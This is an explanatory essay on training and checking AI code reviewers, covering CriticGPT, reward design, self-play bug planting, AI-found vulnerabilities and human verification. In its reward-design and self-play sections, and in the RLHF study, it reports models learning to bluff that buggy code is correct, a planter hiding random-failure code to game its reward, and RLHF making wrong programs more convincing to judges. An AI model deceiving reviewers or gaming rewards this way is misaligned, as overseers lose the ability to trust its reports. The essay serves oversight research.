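McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors in ChatGPT's code. Raters preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of comparisons on natural errors and more than 80% on planted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, but the near match between the two results is a coincidence.

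The contractors were a reasonable but not especially strong comparison group. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, but they sometimes didn't know the software library the code used. They also made fewer comments than the models. The test included only natural errors that an earlier rater had caught, so it provides little evidence about natural errors that people tend to miss.

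False alarms were CriticGPT's main weakness. Contractors working alone produced the fewest invented problems and nitpicks, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, and finally ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues described the rate for their method as still "quite high". Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and mostly kept or deleted its comments, seldom adding their own. These teams' critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's, with fewer false alarms. Raters preferred them to unaided contractors' critiques in 60% of comparisons, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone.

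McAleese and colleagues estimated that without this training, a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computation used in its initial training on text) to miss as few planted bugs. The estimate applies to CriticGPT without the search step, and it is rough because it extends a trend line well beyond the models they trained.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

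Comparing the two percentages probably overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged half of the answers, for example, it found serious problems in 12% of the total. Some of those contractors may also have lowered the rating because a false critique persuaded them.

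The best evidence that planting bugs helps comes from a version of CriticGPT that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code. It did much worse than the regular CriticGPT on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that raters disagreed so often about critiques of unaltered code that the reward model learned a poor standard. However, they evaluated this version only with automatic ratings by GPT-4.

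In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the reviewer did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the reviewer had one attempt to criticise it, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that this imbalance was the reason. A reviewer given more attempts might have done better, but they didn't study this closely.

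### How the penalty for false alarms changes what gets reported

CriticGPT's raters had to weigh false alarms against missed bugs by feel. If someone can settle each report by running the code, developers can set the trade-off directly. Suppose a report of a real flaw earns 1, a false alarm costs *c*, and staying silent earns nothing. If a report has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

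*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is positive when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Suppose a reviewer has four suspicions about a program, with a 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right. The penalty determines which of them are worth reporting:

| Penalty *c* | Reporting pays above | Reports | Expected real flaws | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
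| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 0.25 removes almost half of the false alarms, and the reviewer misses very few additional real flaws. With higher penalties it misses more real flaws, and one of those might be the backdoor.

The right penalty depends on how long a report takes to check. Suppose checking a report takes *t* hours and finding a real flaw saves *v* hours. A report with probability *p* of being right is worth a person's time when *pv* > *t*, or *p* > *t*/*v*. The reward has the same threshold if the penalty *c* is *t*/(*v* − *t*). If a check takes ten minutes and finding the bug saves five hours, *c* should be about 0.03, so the reviewer should report anything with more than about a 3% chance of being right. If a report includes a witness that anyone can run in a minute, the penalty should be even lower. The formula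 doesn't account for the risk that people may stop reading carefully if nearly all reports are false.

The calculation also assumes that training can teach a model which reports are likely to be correct. A model that is equally confident about every possible flaw will report either nearly all of them or nearly none.

### Rewarding a verdict that nobody can check

Developers may also want to reward a reviewer for correctly saying that code is sound. Tests can't confirm that code is sound, so the reward will sometimes go to a reviewer that approves flawed code. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the effects of such a reward in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their model reads a short Python function and calls it "buggy" or "correct". A "buggy" verdict includes an input meant to make the function fail, and it earns *r* if running the code confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. A "correct" verdict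 always earns *b*.

On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that earns *b* every time. If the model finds a failing input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honest reporting should therefore survive training when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1, meaning that honest attempts pay better than bluffs. If developers add a penalty *c* for failed attempts, the condition becomes

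*p* > (*b* + *c*) / (*r* + *c*),

which is the earlier threshold when *b* = 0 and *r* = 1. Bottman and Oblomkov connect their condition to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer.

The condition was tested on two coding models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the reward for an honest attempt was 0.95 times the reward for a bluff, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 2, both kept reporting them and still called nearly 80% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised about nine in ten buggy programs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, because the pressure to report bugs also affected how they judged correct programs. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ratios at which the models' behaviour changes are uncertain.

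Honesty depends on more than the average reward. On logic puzzles with the same reward structure, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that checks each attempt with a lottery that rewards attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first under both rewards. In all four runs with the checker, it recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model's attempts became valid more often and honest attempts eventually earned more reward than bluffs. In all four lottery runs, honesty collapsed. This is a good argument for running the witness during training instead of rewarding reports that look about as reliable as the average.

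In the runs on the easier puzzles that ended in bluffing, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so the model still represented a difference that it had stopped reporting. This resembles the discriminator-critique gap from the first section, except that a badly chosen reward caused this one. McAleese and colleagues found something like the reverse with CriticGPT. They trained separate classifiers to detect altered code, and in the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, their reviewers still named the planted bug about 54% of the time.

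### Letting models plant the bugs

Paying people to plant bugs is slow, and McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do it. Several later projects did this through self-play, in which a model learns from tasks that it or a copy of it creates. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a single model learns both to plant bugs and to fix them. To plant a bug, it damages a real software project and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. An automatic check confirms that the original tests passed before the change and that some fail after it. To fix the bug, the model gets the damaged project and the missing tests and has to make all the tests pass.

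The fixer earns 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on *s*, the share of the fixer's attempts (typically eight) that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic check
- −0.8 if the fixer always succeeds or never succeeds
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

The planter gets a reward of about 0.78 for a bug that the fixer repairs once in eight attempts, but only 0.1 for one that the fixer repairs half the time. So the planter does best with bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair, and it has to find harder ones as the fixer improves.

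The training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The same model improved less when trained on problem descriptions and tests from people. Rewarding the planter simply for valid bugs worked almost as well as its more elaborate reward. Wei and colleagues suspected that this was because a success rate from so few attempts is too noisy to learn much from.

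The instructions to the planter mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the planter mostly made trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and the fixer learned less from them. The best results came from mixing two instructions, one to delete substantial pieces of code and the other to undo changes from the project's history.

Wei and colleagues also explained how a planter could exploit its reward. It could add code that fails at random, so that about 20% of attempts succeed whatever the fixer does, and then make the whole project unreadable to hide the addition from the fixer. The planter would collect nearly the maximum reward and the fixer would learn nothing. They didn't report a model doing this, but they recommended keeping the planter close to real code and its initial instructions, and not running self-play for too long.

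Many planted bugs also teach the fixer nothing. These projects use a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 50 of 63 groups of four attempts, or 79%. In 47 of those 50, every attempt failed.

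They therefore added a stronger model as a teacher. If the teacher can repair a bug that the fixer never repairs, the fixer first learns by imitating the teacher's solution. The planter earns a reward when its bug is useful for training, either because the teacher can demonstrate the repair or because the fixer succeeds only some of the time and less often than the teacher. Over three rounds, the fixer's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play without a teacher. Imitating the teacher on a larger set of ready-made bugs gave 30.8%, so self-play added little on this benchmark.

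This training covers only part of a reviewer's job. The fixers in these two projects learn to trace a failure to its cause, but they start from a task that already contains a failure, and they aren't rewarded for explaining it to a person. A task in *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning programs, comes closer to review. The planted bug added random noise to a program's final predictions but didn't change its validation scores, which a developer would normally check. An untrained model mistook a tiny difference in those scores for the bug and spent 43 turns adjusting the wrong part of the program. After reinforcement learning on planted bugs, the model inspected the code that produced the final predictions and removed the noise within 12 turns. In this one illustrative case, the trained model found a flaw that the usual measurements didn't reveal.

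### Rewarding the critique itself

Other projects train the model that writes the criticism. The simplest reward is for a correct verdict. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives the model a reward of 1 if its verdict on a solution matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. It also trains the model on ordinary programming tasks, where the reward is the share of tests its code passes. The reward for the verdict doesn't depend on the explanation. If half of the solutions are wrong, a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model that correctly rejects `may_withdraw` for an imaginary reason gets the same reward as one that identifies the exact-balance bug.

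*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic to comment on a solution, which a second model then revises using the comments. The better the revision, the more reward the critic receives. Vague complaints receive little reward because they don't help with the revision. But a comment that helps a model repair code may not help a person confirm that the code was wrong. For example, if the critic only writes out the corrected line, the person still has to work out why the old one was a mistake.

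A reviewer can also learn to write tests. A test that fails on the code is a witness, so writing tests comes closest to producing the kind of report the proposal needs. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to write both solutions and tests, and rewards the tests for separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. Rewarding tests only for accepting all correct solutions would encourage trivial tests. For `may_withdraw`, a test that checks only that the function returns True or False would accept every correct version and every version with the backdoor.

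The developers need reliable tests before training starts, though, to know which solutions are correct. They have those for programming exercises, but rarely for a bank's new software. Contractors can plant bugs by hand in code that has no tests. McAleese and colleagues gave this as one reason for using planted bugs, because they wanted a method that would also work on open-ended tasks with no automatic way to recognise a correct answer.

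### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A reviewer can become very good at finding planted flaws and still be poor at finding natural ones. This problem predates the language models discussed here. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) examined small models trained to find simple mistakes, such as using the wrong variable. These detectors were more than 90% accurate on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their reports on real projects were correct.

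He and colleagues traced the drop to two causes by changing one detector's test set in stages. When they replaced the planted bugs with real ones, recall fell by 56% and precision by only 7%. When they then added a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%. The detector missed many real bugs because they looked different from the planted ones, and most of its reports were false because real bugs are rare.

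When bugs are rare, a larger share of a reviewer's reports are false. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of buggy functions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If half of the functions are buggy, as in many training sets, about 99% of its reports are correct. But He and colleagues cite a rate of about one buggy function in 2,000 for real code. Among 2,000 functions, the reviewer would then report 0.9 real bugs and about 20 false ones, so about 4% of its reports would be correct. The one-in-2,000 rate is for simple mistakes in published code, and fresh code from a model probably contains more bugs. Even so, a reviewer that trains mostly on flawed code will overestimate how common flaws are.

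*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that automatically planted bugs may use variable names that no person would choose, or logic that doesn't fit the rest of the program. A reviewer could learn to recognise these signs without understanding the bug. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted by hand were more severe and harder to find than the natural errors in the test. Before OpenAI added the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

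Self-play can make the mismatch worse over time. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plant and repair bugs in short Python programs, rewarding it for planting bugs of medium difficulty. The model drifted towards planting bugs that were hard but unrealistic. It kept getting better at repairing those, but its performance on realistic bugs rose early in training and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had introduced.

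The remedy was a set of 900 realistic bugs. Some came from people, and others were mistakes that models had made while honestly trying to solve a task. The fixer practised on these bugs alongside the planted ones, and the planter earned extra reward for bugs that resembled the realistic ones. Together, these changes raised the average share of bugs repaired from 29.1% with ordinary self-play to 36.1%. Either change alone gave less than 31%. Even a set of only 50 realistic bugs helped.

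Most of the improvement was on errors that models had made on their own. The share of errors repaired rose from 8.7% to 21.3% for one small model's mistakes. For bugs that people had introduced, it rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of fewer than two of the 127 test programs. This is fairly encouraging for reviewing AI-written code, where the natural flaws are models' own mistakes. He and colleagues had found a similar remedy four years earlier. They trained their detectors first on about 150,000 planted bugs of each type, then on a few hundred real ones mixed with a large amount of sound code. Leaving out either stage gave worse results.

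Developers can also train the reviewer on the writer's actual mistakes. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the two models side by side, so the reviewer always trains on the kinds of error the writer currently makes. Hidden tests determine which solutions are wrong. When the tests catch a bug, this avoids the mismatch between planted and real bugs. But if a bug passes the tests, the reviewer learns that the flawed code is correct.

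Relying on tests is a more serious limitation for backdoors. In all three self-play projects that train a fixer, a planted bug counts only if it makes an existing test fail. Code with a backdoor that opens only for one 64-bit payment reference would almost certainly pass every test, so the model that planted it would earn nothing or be penalized. This training therefore gives the reviewer no practice on the flaws a hostile writer would be most likely to hide. Shulman's proposal to reward a model for getting backdoors past a reviewer would provide that practice, because it doesn't depend on tests.

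## When a person can check a reported flaw

However developers train a reviewer, its reports help only if people can tell the real ones from the false ones. This is easier than usual for the exact-balance bug in `may_withdraw`. Anyone can confirm the bug in a minute by running the function with 100 and 100. The mistake is in one line, the specification makes the right answer clear, and the explanation needs no special knowledge. Many reports on real software lack at least one of these advantages.

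### A witness that anyone can run

The best evidence on witnesses comes from computer security, where AI models have reported thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) since 2025. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, are the easiest to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it detects an illegal memory access. A report of a memory error can therefore consist of a single input, and a person can check it by running the program on that input with the tool and seeing whether the program is stopped.

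Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic uses its own models to find flaws that can be checked. Claude gets a copy of a software project on a system cut off from the internet and is asked to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report with steps for reproducing the failure. Another copy of the model then judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on. Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all 112 were real. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, but even that would be excellent.

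An input that triggers a bug shows that the bug is real, even when the reasoning that led to the input was wrong. Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found its first real bug, a memory error in the database program SQLite. The agent started with a vague theory, and the input it wrote exposed a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. Its explanation became clear and accurate only after the program crashed. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report. The team also tried fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, but it failed to find the bug in 150 hours of processor time, whereas running the known input takes a moment.

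A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that Big Sleep finds and reproduces each vulnerability without help, but that a human expert looks at it before Google reports it.

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched real software projects for planted flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a system proved a flaw by submitting a witness, an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. The organisers could check witnesses automatically, so they could be lenient about false alarms. A system whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score.

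According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 that nobody had planted. The 54 are 86% of the 63 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues count, or 77% of the 70 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The totals probably differ because Zhang and colleagues leave out five unscored projects.

The systems also had to judge 13 reports from other analysis tools, and five of the reports were false. A correct verdict earned at most one point, compared with two for a witness, because the organisers considered such judgements partly subjective. Three of the seven teams relied mainly on finding a crashing input that matched the report, and two of those gave no verdict when they couldn't find one. Withholding a verdict was sensible, since failing to find a witness doesn't show that a report is false.

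Witnesses work less well for logic bugs, which are gaps between what the code does and what its designers wanted, such as a login page that admits someone without a password. The program does nothing that a tool like AddressSanitizer would flag as illegal, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check for these bugs. A person may still be able to test the report, for example by trying to log in without a password, but they have to know that the attempt should fail.

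### Reports with nothing to run

The curl project, which develops a free program that moves data across the internet, used to pay for valid security reports. Then people began sending in chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, which were easy to write but slow to refute. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, put such reports at 30% to 70% of submissions, though he said the exact share was hard to assess. He thought many of the senders believed they had found something, because they couldn't tell which of the model's claims were true.

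Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned senders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless ones. It had rewarded people for finding real flaws with almost no penalty for false alarms, and they responded much as a model trained that way would.

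Stenberg doesn't object to AI review itself, and curl works with companies that sell AI tools for analysing code. But he is careful about the word "confirmed". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes his reaction in May 2026 to an AI-written report from Anthropic's program that listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. He found the term a little amusing because the model itself had applied the label.

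### How many findings survived review

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures on AI-found flaws that people then checked. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by May 2026 reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical in severity. The reviewers reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity and confirmed 90.6% of the findings as real. Anthropic (2026) later reported on its public dashboard that, as of 2 November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from Anthropic's models and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%).

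These survival rates are high, especially compared with curl's experience. They also partly answer an earlier criticism in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic announced the model without saying how often it flagged sound code. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also noted that similar models report plausible flaws in code that developers have already repaired.

But the rates apply only to findings that somebody reviewed. The security company Echo warned that these were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If Anthropic sent its most promising candidates first, the rest will be less accurate. By November the firms had reviewed about one in six of the models' 37,966 candidates.

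Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it, or if the developers don't intend to fix it because the affected code is hard to reach. The security firms can make mistakes too. Anthropic suggests the number of repairs as a more reliable measure, although repairs take time. Developers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

### A flaw that fits in a few lines

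Sometimes a person can confirm a flaw by reading the code, without an input that triggers it. The branch in `may_withdraw` that compares a hash with a stored fingerprint was an example, because two lines show that it skips the balance check. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that three teams' systems in DARPA's competition sometimes repaired code without first finding an input that broke it, which can help with flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger. The teams knew this was risky, so they limited how many of these repairs they submitted and submitted them late.

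The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows how far an attacker can go to avoid leaving a few incriminating lines of code. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. In February 2024 the project released a version with a backdoor that could let the attacker into some systems through their remote login program. The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like damaged test samples. A script unpacked it while the software was being built, and the crucial part of that script was only in the release packages, not in the public source code, where other programmers would normally review changes.

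A slowdown, rather than a code review, led to the backdoor's discovery. In March, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. Other people couldn't use the backdoor themselves, because it responded only to someone with the attacker's secret key. But they could repeat his measurements and extract the hidden code from the test files, which soon confirmed that the backdoor was real.

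A reviewer that pointed to the odd script in the release package would have made a useful report even without understanding the rest. But it would have needed access to the package, because the public source code was missing part of the program.

### A specification that settles the question

A witness shows what a program does, and a person still has to compare that with what the program should do. Programmers often use tests for this comparison, but tests can be wrong too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the collections of software problems that Wei and colleagues used to evaluate their bug-fixing model. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole collection) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In July OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks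 in the newer SWE-bench Pro to be broken.

The first figure is higher than it would be for a random sample, because good models keep failing the problems with bad tests. Still, human programmers missed these problems when they screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair ones. A failing test proves only that the test and the code are inconsistent, so a reviewer rewarded for every failing test will sometimes be rewarded for finding errors in the tests.

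The specification also has to define how serious a flaw is, which can be difficult for security flaws. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other programs' tasks, as critical. Help Net Security reports that Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A reviewer can't tell from the source code alone who holds such credentials.

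Echo compared the severity ratings for 27 published flaws. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one, and only one of its eight critical ratings held up. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, and Echo's is small. But the experts may also have agreed with the model because they had much the same information, while maintainers know how people use their software. Anthropic's own figures from May fall in between. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 findings rated high or critical were real, and agreed that 1,094 of them (69%) were that serious.

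Writing the specification as mathematics would remove much of this ambiguity. Leike told Filan that he would be excited to see some formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in the eventual effort to align superintelligent AI, because he wants more confidence than experiments can give, though he didn't know what it would look like. For code, if another model writes the formal specification, a person has to check it, and an omission there can be as hard to notice as a bug.

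### Flaws that pass the obvious test

The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to exploit this kind of omission by writing short C programs that looked innocent and readable but did something harmful. The 2008 contest asked for a program that blacks out parts of an image but leaves a way to recover them.

John Meacham's winning entry used an image format that stores brightness as ordinary digits. His program replaced every digit in the blacked-out area with a zero. A bright pixel with the value 255 became 000, and a dark one with 7 became 0. Both mean black, so the image looked right on screen. But anyone who opened the file as text could tell bright pixels from dark ones by counting the zeros, which is enough to read blacked-out text.

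The contest has become a test case in an online argument about whether checking work is easier than producing it. One participant thought it showed that nobody has an easy way to recognise bug-free software. They looked at the 2008 winners, couldn't tell what the code was doing and expected to need quite a while to find out. Another replied that a unit test would easily expose that year's trick, and recalled that competent engineers could catch almost all the contest's entries with testing and standard tools that flag suspicious code.

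Both have a point, because the result depends on the test. Meacham's program will pass if a programmer only checks that every pixel in the area is black. The programmer can catch the flaw by processing two images that differ only in the area to be hidden and checking that the resulting files are identical. That test is easy to write and run, but the programmer has to realise that the files themselves might leak information. If a reviewer suggested the test, the programmer could confirm the flaw in seconds.

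The second participant had a stronger argument that didn't depend on the contest. Hiding a bug that causes a specific result and survives careful testing and auditing is much harder than hiding just any bug. Companies already manage with some careless or hostile employees. The XZ Utils backdoor supports this to some extent, since the attacker spent over two years on it and it lasted about five weeks. But Freund found it by luck, and a slightly faster version might have lasted much longer.

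The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG lasted for years, and its suspected backdoor was in the specification itself. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can predict. The US standards agency NIST published this method for generating them in 2006, with involvement from the National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. From a secret number *s*, the generator works as follows:

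1. It calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

The standard didn't explain how its authors had chosen *P* and *Q*. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed why this was a problem. Suppose someone chose the points so that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d* secret. They could reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, then multiply it by *d*. Since

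*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

this gives them the next secret number and everything the generator produces afterwards.

Anyone could confirm this by choosing their own points and running the attack. Nobody outside could show that the official points had such a *d*, because calculating it from *P* and *Q* is infeasible, and Shumow and Ferguson didn't claim that anyone had it. The generator was still in the standard in September 2013, six years after the mathematics had become public, when newspapers reported on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden that pointed to a deliberate NSA weakness. The documents convinced most people. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014.

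A reviewer that compared a program with this standard would have found nothing wrong, since a faithful copy of the method includes the weakness. Unexplained numbers don't prove bad intent. DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s that the NSA also helped shape, contained tables of numbers that people long distrusted. Around 1990, researchers publicly described a new kind of attack, and the tables turned out to protect DES against it. In both cases, a report that nobody had justified the numbers would have been correct and easy to check. The sensible response would have been to demand numbers with a known origin, which doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions.

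### Checks that cost more than they save

Even a correct and clear report may not be worth checking. Carlini and colleagues use their second copy of the model partly to filter out reports of bugs that are real but affect perhaps one user in a million. In contrast, Google's security staff and Big Sleep identified a vulnerability in SQLite in 2025 that, according to Google Cloud, attackers already knew about and were about to use. Almost any amount of checking would have been worthwhile in that case.

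For most flaws, whether a person can check a report depends on the cost of their time. Zhang and colleagues tested how well two AI agents could repair the competition's planted flaws. Automatic checks tested whether the repaired program still built, no longer failed on the known input and passed its usual tests. Some repairs passed all three checks and were still wrong, so two people also examined them by hand. The models cost about $340 to run, while the manual review took two person-weeks, which would cost about $4,000 at $50 an hour.

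A repair takes longer to check than a witness (an input that triggers the flaw) because the repair has to work for every input. Developers who use a reviewer need both, since a confirmed flaw remains just as harmful until somebody repairs it.

In Anthropic's project, the number of candidate flaws grew by about 91 a day between 22 May and 2 November 2026, while outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. The comparison is rough because the later count also includes findings from other Claude models, but Anthropic identifies people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, and high-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

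Anthropic has responded partly by skipping the outside check. According to its dashboard, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. This leaves the checking to the people who know the software best, but it also makes them deal with the false alarms, the same work that exhausted curl's developers.

Duplicate reports of a flaw make more work for the person checking them. One system in DARPA's final produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for one planted flaw before it ran out of resources. Each input was valid evidence of the flaw, but a person would have learned almost nothing from any after the first. Software can group crashes that occur at the same place in a program, and all seven teams used some method to remove duplicates. Logic bugs are harder to group because two descriptions of the same bug may have little in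 common.

### People who can't follow the report

With a witness, such as a program that exploits the flaw, a person can confirm a flaw they don't fully understand. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking two complicated attacks that Mythos Preview had written against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They aren't kernel developers and expected their explanation of the attacks to contain some mistakes. But they were very confident that the attacks worked, because running the model's program gave them full control of the machine.

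A person can confirm that a kernel has a flaw without understanding how its code works, but they need that understanding to judge a proposed repair or to decide whether somebody planted the flaw deliberately.

Without a witness, people need to know what to look for. Leike has described giving AI assistance to people who couldn't program and asking them to judge code, and they didn't know what to ask. An AI reviewer that reports flaws without being asked avoids part of this difficulty, but a person who can't think of a question may not recognise a bad answer either. The curl reports came from people in roughly this position, who passed on a model's claims because they couldn't tell that the claims were wrong.

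People who can program also make mistakes when judging a model's answers, and training the model on their approval can lead them to make more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by asking people to judge a model's answers, from before and after RLHF, to questions about long texts and to programming problems. The judges had three to ten minutes per answer and could test the model's programs with their own inputs.

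Although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, RLHF made it better at convincing the judges but no better at solving the problems. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the text questions and 18.3 points on the programs. After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Some passed every test the judges had written and still failed on other inputs.

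The problem with human ratings is worse than the algebra in the first section implied, because that algebra held the raters' chance of catching a flaw fixed, and the experiment suggests that training can lower it. If raters begin by catching 25% of flaws, a drop of 18 points leaves them catching 7%. With a penalty nine times the gain, that is below the 10% threshold, so training would favour flawed code that it had previously discouraged.

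The result doesn't show that professional code review fails in the same way. The judges had only a few minutes, far less than OpenAI's contractors typically spent on a critique, and had no AI reviewer to help them. With more time or a good AI reviewer, they might have caught many of the faulty programs. But AI reviewers are meant to reduce the human time spent on each piece of code, so the time pressure is realistic.

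A reviewer trained on people's approval could become more convincing in the same way, as Filan feared. The damage depends on how often people accept false reports compared with real ones. Suppose half of a reviewer's reports are real, and people accept 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 75% of the accepted reports are real. If the reviewer learns to write more convincing false reports, and people accept 60% of them, only 60% of the accepted reports are real, even though people accept more reports overall.

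Leike's randomised trial with planted flaws could help measure this damage. The trial should also include sound code with invented reports of flaws, because a persuasive reviewer might lead people to find more planted flaws but also to reject more sound code. Developers would need to repeat the trial during training, since Wen and colleagues found that the same people became easier to fool as the model changed.

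## How reviewing compares with writing in cost and skill

The loop needs people who can check the reviewer's reports, but it also needs a reviewer that is cheap enough to run on every change and skilled enough to find the writer's mistakes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. It automatically reviews every pull request (a proposed change submitted for review before merging) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside users.

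### Why the reviewer needs the whole project

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Such reviews are fast, but a change can be faulty because of how it interacts with unchanged code. Suppose a programmer rewrites the function `may_withdraw` to count in cents, while the cash machine's software, in another file, still sends euros. Every changed line looks right, but when a customer with 100 euros asks for 500, the function treats the request as 500 cents and approves it. A reviewer has to open the other file to find this bug, and the surest way to confirm it is to run the two together.

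OpenAI gives its AI reviewer the whole repository (all of a project's files) and lets it run code. When the general-purpose model GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised so many false alarms that the real problems were hard to pick out. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review helped further.

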